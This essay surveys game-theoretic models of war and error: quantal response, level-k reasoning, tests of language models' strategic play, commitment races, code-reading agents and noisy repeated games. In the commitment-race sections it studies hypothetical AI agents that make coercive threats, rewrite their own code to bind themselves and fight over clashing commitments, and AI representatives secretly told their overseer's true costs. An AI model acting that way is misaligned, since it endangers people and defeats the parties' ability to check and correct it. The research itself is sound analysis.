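Political scientists often use logit regression to estimate what makes war more likely. In its usual form, this method assumes each factor, such as the balance of forces, either always raises or always lowers the chance of war. Logit regression shares a formula with logit quantal response, but leaves out how each side responds to what it expects the other to do.

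In *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, Signorino (1999) built these expectations into the statistical model. He simulated data from a simple crisis game, so he knew the true effects, and then fitted an ordinary logit regression to the data. Its estimates led to wrong conclusions about the effects, and its fitted probabilities could be far from the true ones.

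*Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models* (Signorino and Yilmaz, 2003) uses a small game to explain the problem. An attacker decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender decides whether to resist or give in. Say the attacker gets 5 if the defender gives in, −5 if there is a war and 0 if it doesn't attack, and both sides have a precision of 1. The table shows what happens as the defender becomes more willing to fight.

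| Defender's payoff from war minus its payoff from giving in | Chance that it would resist | Chance of attack | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 99% | 2% |
| −2 | 12% | 98% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

War is rare against weak defenders, because they give in, and against strong ones, because attackers leave them alone. A researcher with data only on weak defenders would conclude that resolve causes war, while one with data only on strong defenders would conclude that resolve prevents it. Signorino and Yilmaz show that collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, because the regression has the wrong functional form.

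Signorino's method changed the assessment of a prominent game-theoretic model of war, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman had published in 1992. His reanalysis found "at best modest" support for it.

In *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) applied a similar method to crises in which one state tried to stop another from attacking its ally or protégé. Contrary to an earlier study of such crises, they found that nuclear weapons, the long-term balance of forces, alliances, arms transfers and trade all affected whether deterrence succeeded. Many of these factors raised the chance of war over part of their range and lowered it over another part. The model matched over 93% of the outcomes in the data.

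Oddly, an alliance between the defender and its protégé seemed to make an attack more likely. Signorino and Tarar suggest that this may be because an attacker that expects an ally to intervene starts a crisis only if it is quite willing to fight.

These studies are good evidence that statistical models of war should include each side's expectations about the other, but not that leaders make errors in choosing. Signorino and Yilmaz assume that the players make errors, but only for mathematical convenience. Signorino and Tarar assume instead that each side has private information about its own payoffs and chooses without error. *Strategic interaction and interstate crises* (2008) combines quantal response with private information and lets the sides learn about each other over time.

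### Can the model fit anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that unless we restrict the errors, quantal response can match any set of probabilities in any single game, provided every action has some chance of being chosen. This is true even if a player's errors about different actions are independent and average zero.

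Their proof shows how to construct errors that fit the behaviour. Take the game in which attacking always pays 1 more, and suppose that both sides hold back 90% of the time. The errors fit if each player overestimates the value of holding back by 1.5 nine times in ten, which is enough to make it look better than attacking, and underestimates it by 13.5 the rest of the time. These errors average zero and reproduce the behaviour exactly, but they don't explain why the players hold back.

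The logit version rules this out, because a player always chooses a better action more often than a worse one. It can still be too flexible to test with one simple game. In the Chicken example, we can fit any rate of fighting between 7.7% and 50% by adjusting the precision, so a perfect fit would tell us very little.

A better test is to estimate the precision in one game and use it to predict behaviour in another. If people fight 19% of the time in the Chicken example, their precision is 1, and they should attack 73% of the time in the game where attacking always has a payoff 1 higher. Haile and colleagues describe mixed results from tests of this kind. A single distribution of errors explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs in the traveller's dilemma, but other researchers rejected a fixed distribution or found that it predicted poorly across games. These mixed results are a reason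 not to forecast a war using a precision estimated in a laboratory game.

Haile and colleagues say their theorem criticises only what a good fit can show, not quantal response itself. They propose tests that limit how errors may change when the game changes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, had already responded to a draft of Haile and colleagues' paper by restricting behaviour directly. A player must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and must choose an action more often if its expected payoff rises while the others stay the same. Each action must also have some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities must change smoothly with the payoffs.

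These conditions determine the direction of the effect in the two earlier examples, even without the logit formula. In the Chicken game, if the sides behave alike, each must fight between 7.7% and 50% of the time, so noise can only raise the chance of war. Where attacking always has the higher payoff, each side must attack more than half the time, so noise can only lower the chance of mutual attack from 100%, and never below 25%. The exact figures at a precision of 1 or 5 depend on the logit formula.

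*Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, a later response by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, develops a version that predicts a set of possible behaviours instead of a single point. This avoids the need to choose a particular formula for the errors.

### How noisy are language models?

Language models also use a logit formula. A model gives each possible next word a score, and the software usually picks a word with probability proportional to e<sup>score/T</sup>, where T is a setting called temperature. But these scores are not payoffs, so a model's choices in a game need not follow quantal response.

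*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) tested this on a task without an opponent. In 400 scenarios, language models saw the colour of a ball and had to infer which of two boxes it came from. The estimated precision fell as the temperature rose, from close to infinite at 0 to 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1.0. If temperature were the only source of noise and the scores were proportional to the payoffs, doubling the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 would have halved the precision to about 6.6, a larger drop than the one observed.

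In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) compared models with people in all 144 games that are possible when two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. For each game, they identified the action that game theory recommends and calculated how much it gained against an opponent who chose at random. They fitted a logit curve to see how strongly this gain affected each model's choices.

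The four open-weight models chose the recommended action between 71% and 89% of the time. The choices of two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1 depended on the gain about twice as strongly as human choices did. The choices of GPT-OSS, which reasons in text before it answers, depended on the gain only about as strongly as human choices did, yet they were the closest to equilibrium play. A low estimate of this dependence therefore doesn't always mean more mistakes, because a player that correctly predicts its opponent has good reason to ignore which action would do best against a random one.

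*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested newer models on matching pennies, a game in which Row wins if the two players' choices match and Column wins if they differ. In equilibrium, increasing one of Row's prizes doesn't change how often Row chooses each action, because Row's choices only need to keep Column indifferent. But all six models, including versions of Gemini, Qwen and Claude Haiku, responded to their own prize when playing as Row. The estimated effects ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, whereas the equilibrium prediction was zero.

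Quantal response predicts an effect in this direction, because players choose an action more often when its payoff is higher. A simple habit of going for the bigger prize would produce the same effect. The six estimates are so similar that a shared habit seems at least as plausible as six equally noisy players.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives the strongest reasons for caution. Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied seven language models in 1,855 interactions, including a bluffing game. In that game, each player receives a secret number, claims a number at least as high, and decides which claims to challenge. The language models' bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. A single fitted bluffing rate for each language model predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response model they tried.

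The estimates were also sensitive to how the researchers ran the games. In the first release of the study, a limit on answer length made some models return nothing, and the software silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. A precision fitted to those data would have partly measured the software's behaviour. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the game differently, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. They conclude that a fitted precision summarises how one model behaves with one set of payoffs, and is not a general measure of its rationality.

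Repeating the same decision can help separate noise from consistent mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with versions of Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. For each game, each model faces 100 scenarios ten times and another 400 once. The repeated answers help estimate each model's precision and its lapse rate, which is how often it answers without regard to the payoffs.

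The distinction between random and consistent error would matter in a crisis. One model might attack at random in 10% of crises, while another always attacks in one particular kind of crisis, which makes up 10% of the total. Both would have the same average attack rate. A second, independent run in the same crisis would usually not repeat a mistaken attack by the first model, but it would repeat one by the second.

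## Shallow reasoning and limited time to think

A player can also make the same mistake every time because it stops thinking about its opponent too soon. In the mid-1990s, the economists Rosemarie Nagel, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed models of players who reason only a fixed number of steps ahead. In these level-k models, a level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, and usually picks at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0 and picks the best response to that. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on. If BR(a) is the best response to an opponent's action a, a level-k player chooses

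a<sub>k</sub> = BR(a<sub>k−1</sub>)

Nagel tested this with the beauty contest game, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0. Nagel's subjects picked 36.7 on average. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) describes people in this game as typically a mix of levels 0, 1 and 2, with very few playing the equilibrium.

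A low level of reasoning doesn't always mean low ability. Someone who could work through ten steps will still pick 22.2 if they think everyone else stops after one step.

In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy. A player who takes k steps assumes that the others are spread over all the lower steps, and gives those who take j steps the weight

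f<sub>k</sub>(j) = (τ<sup>j</sup>/j!) / Σ<sub>m=0</sub><sup>k−1</sup> (τ<sup>m</sup>/m!)

where τ is the average number of steps in the whole population. If τ is 1.5, a player who takes two steps thinks that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% take one step. This player expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7, while a level-2 player picks 22.2.

### One more step in Chicken

In the version of Chicken from the previous section, fighting is better only if the probability that the other side fights is less than 1/13. A level-0 player fights half the time, so a level-1 player yields. A level-2 player expects its opponent to yield, so it fights. A level-3 player expects a fight, so it yields, and the pattern repeats at higher levels.

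| | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Both yield | Level 2 gets its way | Both yield |
| Level 2 | Level 2 gets its way | War | Level 2 gets its way |
| Level 3 | Both yield | Level 2 gets its way | Both yield |

Two level-2 players always go to war. If both learned to think one step further, to level 3, they would never fight, but another step would make them fight again. Level-3 players keep the peace because each wrongly expects the other to fight, not because they understand each other.

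The cognitive hierarchy model gives a less extreme result because each player allows for some opponents who choose at random. With τ at 1.5, a player who takes two steps thinks its opponent is 20% likely to fight, so it yields, as does everyone who takes more steps. Only the random players fight, and war breaks out in about 1.2% of encounters. With τ at 3, a player who takes three steps thinks that only 12% of the others choose at random and that the rest will yield. It therefore fights, and enough players take exactly three steps to raise the risk of war to about 6%.

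| Average number of steps, τ | Chance of war between two random players |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 4.2% |

*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) varies how much weight a player gives to opponents far below its own level of reasoning, with the level-k model at one end of the scale and the cognitive hierarchy model at the other. In Chicken, a player who thinks that all its opponents either choose at random (no steps of reasoning) or take one step should fight only if it thinks that fewer than about 15% of them choose at random.

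### How much depends on level 0

In the preemption game, a side should strike if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to strike. If a level-0 player strikes half the time, a level-1 player strikes. A level-2 player expects this and strikes too, as does every player above it. If a level-0 player strikes only 30% of the time, every higher-level player waits. In both cases, reasoning beyond the first step doesn't change the player's choice.

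A coin toss is only one guess about how an unreflective player behaves. If such a player considered only the best outcome of each action, it would wait, because peace is worth 10 and a successful surprise attack only 6. If it considered only the worst outcome of each, it would strike, because mutual war is worth −4 and suffering a surprise attack −10. The same payoffs therefore lead to peace at every level of reasoning if the unreflective player is assumed to wait, and to war at every level if it is assumed to strike.

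If a level-0 player decides whether to attack by tossing a coin, the forecasts for different stocks of weapons match those in the earlier example with slight uncertainty, because both depend on whether a 50% chance of attack justifies striking.

### Measuring the depth of language models

We can't use Chicken to measure how deeply a player reasons, because a player who yields could be level 1, 3 or 5. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) reports the same flaw in a negotiation game that researchers had used to test language models. In a simple version of that game, a level-2 player makes the same proposal as a level-0 player.

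The beauty contest avoids this problem. Kader and Lee asked each of six models for 100 independent guesses and estimated τ from the answers. The table shows some of their estimates, including some from older data on people.

| | Two-thirds of the average, 11 players | Two-thirds of the average, 2 players | Four-thirds of the average, 11 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI o1 | 4.42 | 7.09 | 0.95 |
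| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0, with reasoning | 2.46 | 1.86 | 0.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

Models that reason in text before answering generally scored higher. But almost every model's estimated reasoning depth fell to zero when the target was four-thirds of the average, which makes the best guess rise with each step of reasoning instead of falling. Kader and Lee suggest that models mostly learned from discussions of the usual version, so part of the apparent depth may be memory. The estimates for people are unstable too. In a version that didn't specify the number of players, the estimate was 3.01.

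Depth of reasoning also varies between kinds of game. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models in 13 games, using a method that combines the cognitive hierarchy with quantal response. o1's estimated depth was 4.7 in a zero-sum game and 0.1 in a game like the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.1 in the same zero-sum game and 4.2 in a version of Stag Hunt. A low score may not mean shallow reasoning, because the method assumes that a model's only goal is its payoff in the game. A model trained to prefer cooperation would look like a poor reasoner in a prisoner's dilemma.

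Zhang and Sarkar tested newer models in games where each depth of reasoning, up to nine or ten steps, leads to a different action. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other player. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on. Each model either read a description of how deeply its opponent reasoned or saw 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table shows how often the four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro) chose the right action. The past choices in these results contained little random error.

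| Game | Model reads a description of the opponent's depth | Model sees the opponent's past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for slightly less than the other player | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| A similar game with five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay their bids | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 units by making demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The models could usually follow a long chain of reasoning if they knew where to stop, but they often could not work that out from the opponent's behaviour. Of the four games, they did worst in the one about dividing a resource, which is the closest to bargaining before a war.

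Sonnet had the lowest scores when it read a description, mostly because it stopped one step too early against deeper opponents. Zhang and Sarkar found that it calculated the individual steps correctly. In the beauty contest, stopping one step early raises the guess from 14.8 to 22.2. In Chicken, it reverses the choice, so a player facing a level-2 opponent fights and gets −10 instead of correctly yielding and getting 2.

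Models can also reason too far. When the past choices came from an opponent that didn't reason at all, the models identified its behaviour correctly but then kept reasoning for several more steps.

Copies of one model may all stop reasoning at the same step. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models. In the beauty contest, each size concentrated on one or two numbers, while people's guesses were spread over several levels. Raising the temperature only widened the spread around a model's usual guess. Teo's paper is a working draft about small models, but the result suggests a risk in Chicken. If half of all people fight and half yield, two people chosen at random go to war 25% of the time, whereas two copies of a model that always plays level 2 would both fight and go to war every time.

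People may also change how they play when they face a machine. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people picked lower numbers in a beauty contest against language models than against other people. This would make sense if they expected the models to reason more deeply. In Chicken, a person who expects an opponent to reason one step further switches from fighting to yielding, or the reverse.

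Deeper reasoning helps only a player who judges the others correctly. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament in which people beat language models at Colonel Blotto, a game where each side divides its troops between several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. The results fit the idea that people more often used well-judged rules of medium depth, while many models relied on stock patterns.

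### Commitment races

An agent that could work out what its opponent will do may still have reason not to take the time. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats if it expects the victim to give in. Whichever agent commits first can therefore gain concessions from the other. In Chicken, for example, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve.

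An agent loses a commitment race if it learns what its rival has committed to before making its own commitment, because it then has to adapt. Being "first" therefore depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time.

We can model the race as a game of Chicken. Suppose each side can either commit immediately or study its rival first. If only one commits immediately, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both study first, each has an even chance of then committing before the other, so each gets 3 on average. If both commit immediately, they fight and each gets −10.

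If A thinks B is 5% likely to bind itself without looking, then binding itself without looking is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.3 to A, while studying B first is worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.95. A therefore binds itself without looking. If B reasons the same way, it is certain to do the same, and they go to war even though each thought the other was only 5% likely to act this way. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side would bind itself without looking only one time in 13.

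Commitments can clash even when they aren't greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than your share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

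The two rules can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of a resource, B has no use for more than 50, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 116.7 and they fight. If they had committed to the opposite rules, A would have demanded 50 and B 33.3, leaving 16.7 unclaimed.

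### Would smarter agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent may make a dangerous commitment, because it may have to choose before it has done the thinking that would reveal the danger. Its choice depends on how wise it is when it commits, which may be early in its development. Both sides would be better off if they both waited, but each gains by committing slightly sooner than the other.

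Skill at prediction can even be a disadvantage. Suppose B always finds out what A has committed to and then chooses the best response. A can safely commit to fighting, which gives A a payoff of 4 and B a payoff of 2. This threat works because B can find out about it. If B were known to be unable to find out, A would have to worry about a crash.

Another objection is that people rarely make such threats today. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AGI might only have to change its own code. He adds that an AGI might also care less about its reputation. These are reasons to take commitment races seriously, but they are not evidence of how often the races would occur. Kokotajlo is unsure that the problem is a big one. An agent clever enough to understand the race might make only flexible commitments, provided it saw the need for flexibility before making a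 rigid one.

### Commitments that allow for a clash

Agents could commit to a way of resolving clashes between their commitments. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which incompatible commitments at one level trigger another round of bargaining at the next. In the earlier bargaining example, A insisted on at least 65 and B on at least 45, so they fought, although war was worth only 50 to A and 30 to B. If both had also agreed to reduce their demands equally in case of a clash, they would have settled on 60 and 40.

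But this rule rewards larger demands. If A had opened with 75, it would have received 65 and B 35. The sides could also disagree about the rule, and would then need another rule to settle that.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, a way to reduce the harm without changing the bargaining. Two parties who delegate a negotiation to representatives, such as AI systems, agree to change the representatives' instructions so that every possible outcome is at least as good for both parties as it would have been under the original instructions. The parties don't need to know how likely each outcome is.

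In Chicken, for example, the parties could agree to replace war with a mock battle that is worth −1 to each instead of −10. Their representatives must still choose as if a clash were worth −10. They then act as they would have without the agreement, so neither party can lose from it, and both gain if there is a clash.

The agreement fails if one party secretly tells its representative the true cost. A representative that knows a clash is worth only −1 will fight whenever it thinks the other is less than 25% likely to fight, compared with the original limit of 1/13, or about 8%. Each party must therefore be able to check the other's instructions. Clifton notes that this version of the idea relies on strong abilities to commit and to disclose information.

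A related proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it treats as if it mattered. In Clifton's example, an AI responds to a threat to simulate clouds just as it would to a threat against what its overseer values. If an enemy carried out a threat to simulate clouds, nobody would suffer much.

When private information is the obstacle to peace, agents could use conditional disclosure, in which one side reveals a secret only if the other has committed to a particular agreement. In the earlier example, B offered a strong A too little, and the resulting war was worth 70 to A and 10 to B. Suppose A could prove its strength only by revealing a secret weapon. B could first commit not to exploit the secret, and to hold a lottery that A wins with probability 0.8 if A proves it is strong. The lottery would be worth 80 to A and 20 to B. Russia and Japan had no such option in 1904,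 because Russia could not have promised to ignore a Japanese war plan after seeing it.

AI systems could have copies of themselves do the inspection and report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in 2022 that agents who can disclose information conditionally and make binding commitments always have an efficient equilibrium. But the agents still have to find that equilibrium, so their commitments could conflict.

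### Agents that read each other's code

Conditional commitments work only if each side can tell what the other has committed to. Each side can reveal its commitment by acting through a program that the other's program can read. In a prisoner's dilemma, each program could be written to cooperate only if the other's code is identical to its own. This is fragile, because a single extra space in one program would make both defect.

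A more flexible program, called FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof are sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this from their code. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and the FairBots find it and cooperate.

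Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but real programs have limited memory and time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for programs with such limits. Two FairBots can still cooperate if each can search through long enough proofs, and their code doesn't have to be identical.

If the limit on its proof search is too low, a FairBot finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated. If A's program stops searching too soon and defects, B's program can't prove that A's will cooperate, however long it searches, and defects too.

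In the preemption game, the effect of the limit depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. The table compares two rules for this case, with both programs following the same rule.

| Rule | Search too short | Search long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wait only if there is a proof that the other will wait | Both strike | Both wait |
| Strike only if there is a proof that the other will strike | Both wait | Both strike |

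The argument that makes two FairBots cooperate also explains the last entry, even though the second rule looks more peaceful. If "both programs strike" has a proof, both will find it and strike, so by Löb's theorem it does have a proof. These programs avoid striking only if they stop searching before they find that proof.

Today's AI systems are neural networks with billions of learned parameters, and a proof of what one would do in a crisis might be far too long to find. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. If the search for a proof usually fails, two systems that wait only when they can prove there will be peace will usually strike.

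## Mistakes and unreliable agents in repeated dealings

Two AI systems that cannot prove what they will do may still learn to trust each other if they meet many times. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile for both. But the threat works badly if either side can defect by mistake.

The examples below use the standard payoffs. Each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

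### How one slip becomes a feud

The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, but A defects by mistake in round 4. *C* stands for cooperating, *D* for defecting, and an asterisk marks a mistake.

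| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | C | D* | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| B | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | D* | D | D |

This sequence comes from *Include noise*, a page in the documentation of Axelrod, a software library for running such tournaments. In round 5, B copies A's mistaken defection while A copies B's cooperation. They then take turns defecting until B makes a mistake in round 8. After that both defect, and only another mistake can change the pattern.

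If each side makes the wrong move 1% of the time, a mistake occurs about once in 50 rounds. A mistake during peace starts a feud in which the two sides take turns defecting. The next mistake is equally likely to restore peace or to make both sides defect. Returning to peace after the first mistake therefore takes about 150 rounds on average, and peace then lasts about 50 rounds. In the long run, each side cooperates only half the time and gets 2.25 per round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

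Making mistakes rarer doesn't change this long-run average. At an error rate of 0.1%, peace lasts about 500 rounds and feuds about 1,500. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance drops sharply however low the error rate is. Rarer mistakes do help if the relationship is likely to end before one happens.

### Forgiveness, contrition and switching

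One repair is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after the other side has defected. How often it can safely forgive depends on the payoffs. An opponent that defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the player retaliates, the opponent loses 3 in the next round. If the player forgives with probability *g*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), which offsets the gain only if *g* is at most one-third.

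If two players each forgive one defection in three, a slip leads to only two retaliations on average. With a 1% error rate, they cooperate about 97% of the time. Molander found that some generosity lets tit-for-tat recover from errors without inviting exploitation. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) reports a similar 1992 result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in which tit-for-tat is not the final winner when strategies compete with random errors.

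The safe amount of generosity can be very small. If the payoff from exploiting a cooperator rose from 5 to 5.9, a player who forgave more than about 3% of defections would be worth exploiting.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, if A defects by accident, it accepts one retaliation from B without retaliating in turn, and cooperation resumes. This works only if A knows it defected. If B mistakenly thinks A defected, A sees B's retaliation as an unprovoked attack, and the two begin a cycle of retaliation.

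A third strategy, win-stay lose-shift (also called Pavlov), repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. If A defects by mistake, A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

The table compares how each strategy recovers when both sides use it, and how it does against an opponent that always defects.

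| Strategy | After one mistaken defection | Average payoff against constant defection | Constant defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A feud until another mistake ends it | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one-third | Two retaliations on average | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | One round in which both defect | 0.5 | 3 |

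Win-stay lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes, but a constant defector does as well against it as an honest partner would. Wu and Axelrod (1995) concluded in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the strategy is not robust. They found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, and that contrition works even better against players who have.

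People also seem to do best with some patience. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a player's move was sometimes not the one they had chosen. When the payoffs could support cooperation, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives defections at random, whatever the reason for them. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) proposes that a player should instead estimate what its opponent meant to do. Suppose 5% of opponents always try to defect, the rest always try to cooperate, and everyone makes the wrong move 1% of the time. An opponent that defects in the first round is about 84% likely to be hostile. If it cooperates for two rounds and then defects, the chance is about 0.05%. This reasoning would be less safe against an opponent that cooperated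 at first to avoid punishment for defecting later.

### Why a feud may end without another mistake

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) describes feuds that start by mistake but end because the two sides reason about how they started. Two groups take turns acting, and each new generation sees only whether the other group's last move looked peaceful or aggressive. Groups sometimes mistake a peaceful move for an aggressive one, but never the reverse. Either group may be hostile by nature and always act aggressively. A peaceful group prefers peace but wants to fight if the other side fights.

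Let μ<sub>0</sub> be the initial chance that the other group is hostile, and π the chance of misreading a peaceful move. A generation that sees aggression at time *t* believes that the other group is hostile with probability

μ<sub>t</sub> = μ<sub>0</sub> / [μ<sub>0</sub> + (1 − μ<sub>0</sub>)(1 − (1 − π)<sup>t</sup>)]

Suppose μ<sub>0</sub> is 10%, π is 1%, and the payoffs are those of the earlier preemption game. A generation offers peace if it thinks the other group is less than about 70% likely to be hostile. If the first move looks aggressive, the next generation puts the chance of hostility at 92% and fights back. The other group sees real aggression and fights too. But a generation that sees aggression after five moves knows that any of them could have started the conflict by mistake, so it puts the chance at 69% and offers peace. If neither group is hostile, the fighting usually stops.

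The table shows what happens between two peaceful groups when one of the probabilities changes.

| Chance of misreading a peaceful move | Initial chance that the other group is hostile | Moves between unconditional peace offers | Share of time in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5 | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 49 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 1.0% |

Better information hardly reduces the time groups spend in conflict, and reducing their initial suspicion of each other helps more. When groups rarely misread each other, an aggressive signal is stronger evidence of hostility, so the few feuds that do start last longer.

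These feuds depend on limited memory. If a group learned that the other side had misread one of the group's peaceful moves, it would realise that the other side's aggression was only a response, and would offer peace at once. AI systems that kept complete records and could compare them might avoid such feuds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that cycles continue when groups remember any fixed number of past signals. But the model requires that peace be the best response to peace. In a prisoner's dilemma, its short-lived generations would always defect.

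### When the other side might be a simple machine

The possibility of a flawed opponent can also help rational players cooperate. If perfect players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 1,000 rounds, they never cooperate. In the last round, both defect because neither can retaliate later. Both know this in round 999, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

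In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that a little doubt about whether a player is rational can prevent cooperation from breaking down. Suppose A is rational, but B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is a machine that can only play tit-for-tat. With 100 rounds left, B could cooperate until A first defects, and then defect to the end. This gives B 300 points if A is the machine and at least 99 if A is rational, for an average of at least 119, compared with 100 if both defected throughout.

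A has a reason to imitate the machine. If A defects without provocation, B learns that A is rational, and both sides then defect for the rest of the game. When many rounds remain, A would lose far more from mutual defection than it gains by defecting once.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length. If we exclude equilibria that both players could improve on, with these payoffs and a 10% chance of facing the machine, defection can begin only in the last 63 rounds. With a 1% chance, it can begin only in the last 603. A 1,000-round game would therefore start with at least 937 rounds of cooperation in the first case and 397 in the second. Kreps and colleagues note that these limits are not tight, so cooperation could last longer.

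Cooperation can survive even if B knows that A is rational, as long as A isn't sure that B knows. A then keeps pretending to be the machine, and B acts as if it were deceived because this benefits B as well.

The kind of doubt matters, however. If only one side suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, both still defect throughout. If both sides suspect this, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. The tit-for-tat result also assumes that A never defects by accident, since doing so even once would prove to B that A was not the machine.

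Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested this model in a laboratory and found that it predicted people's behaviour well.

### Stubborn bargainers

The same kind of imitation can be harmful in bargaining. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two sides, each of which may be irrationally stubborn and insist on a fixed share forever. A rational side can pretend to be stubborn in the hope that the other will give in.

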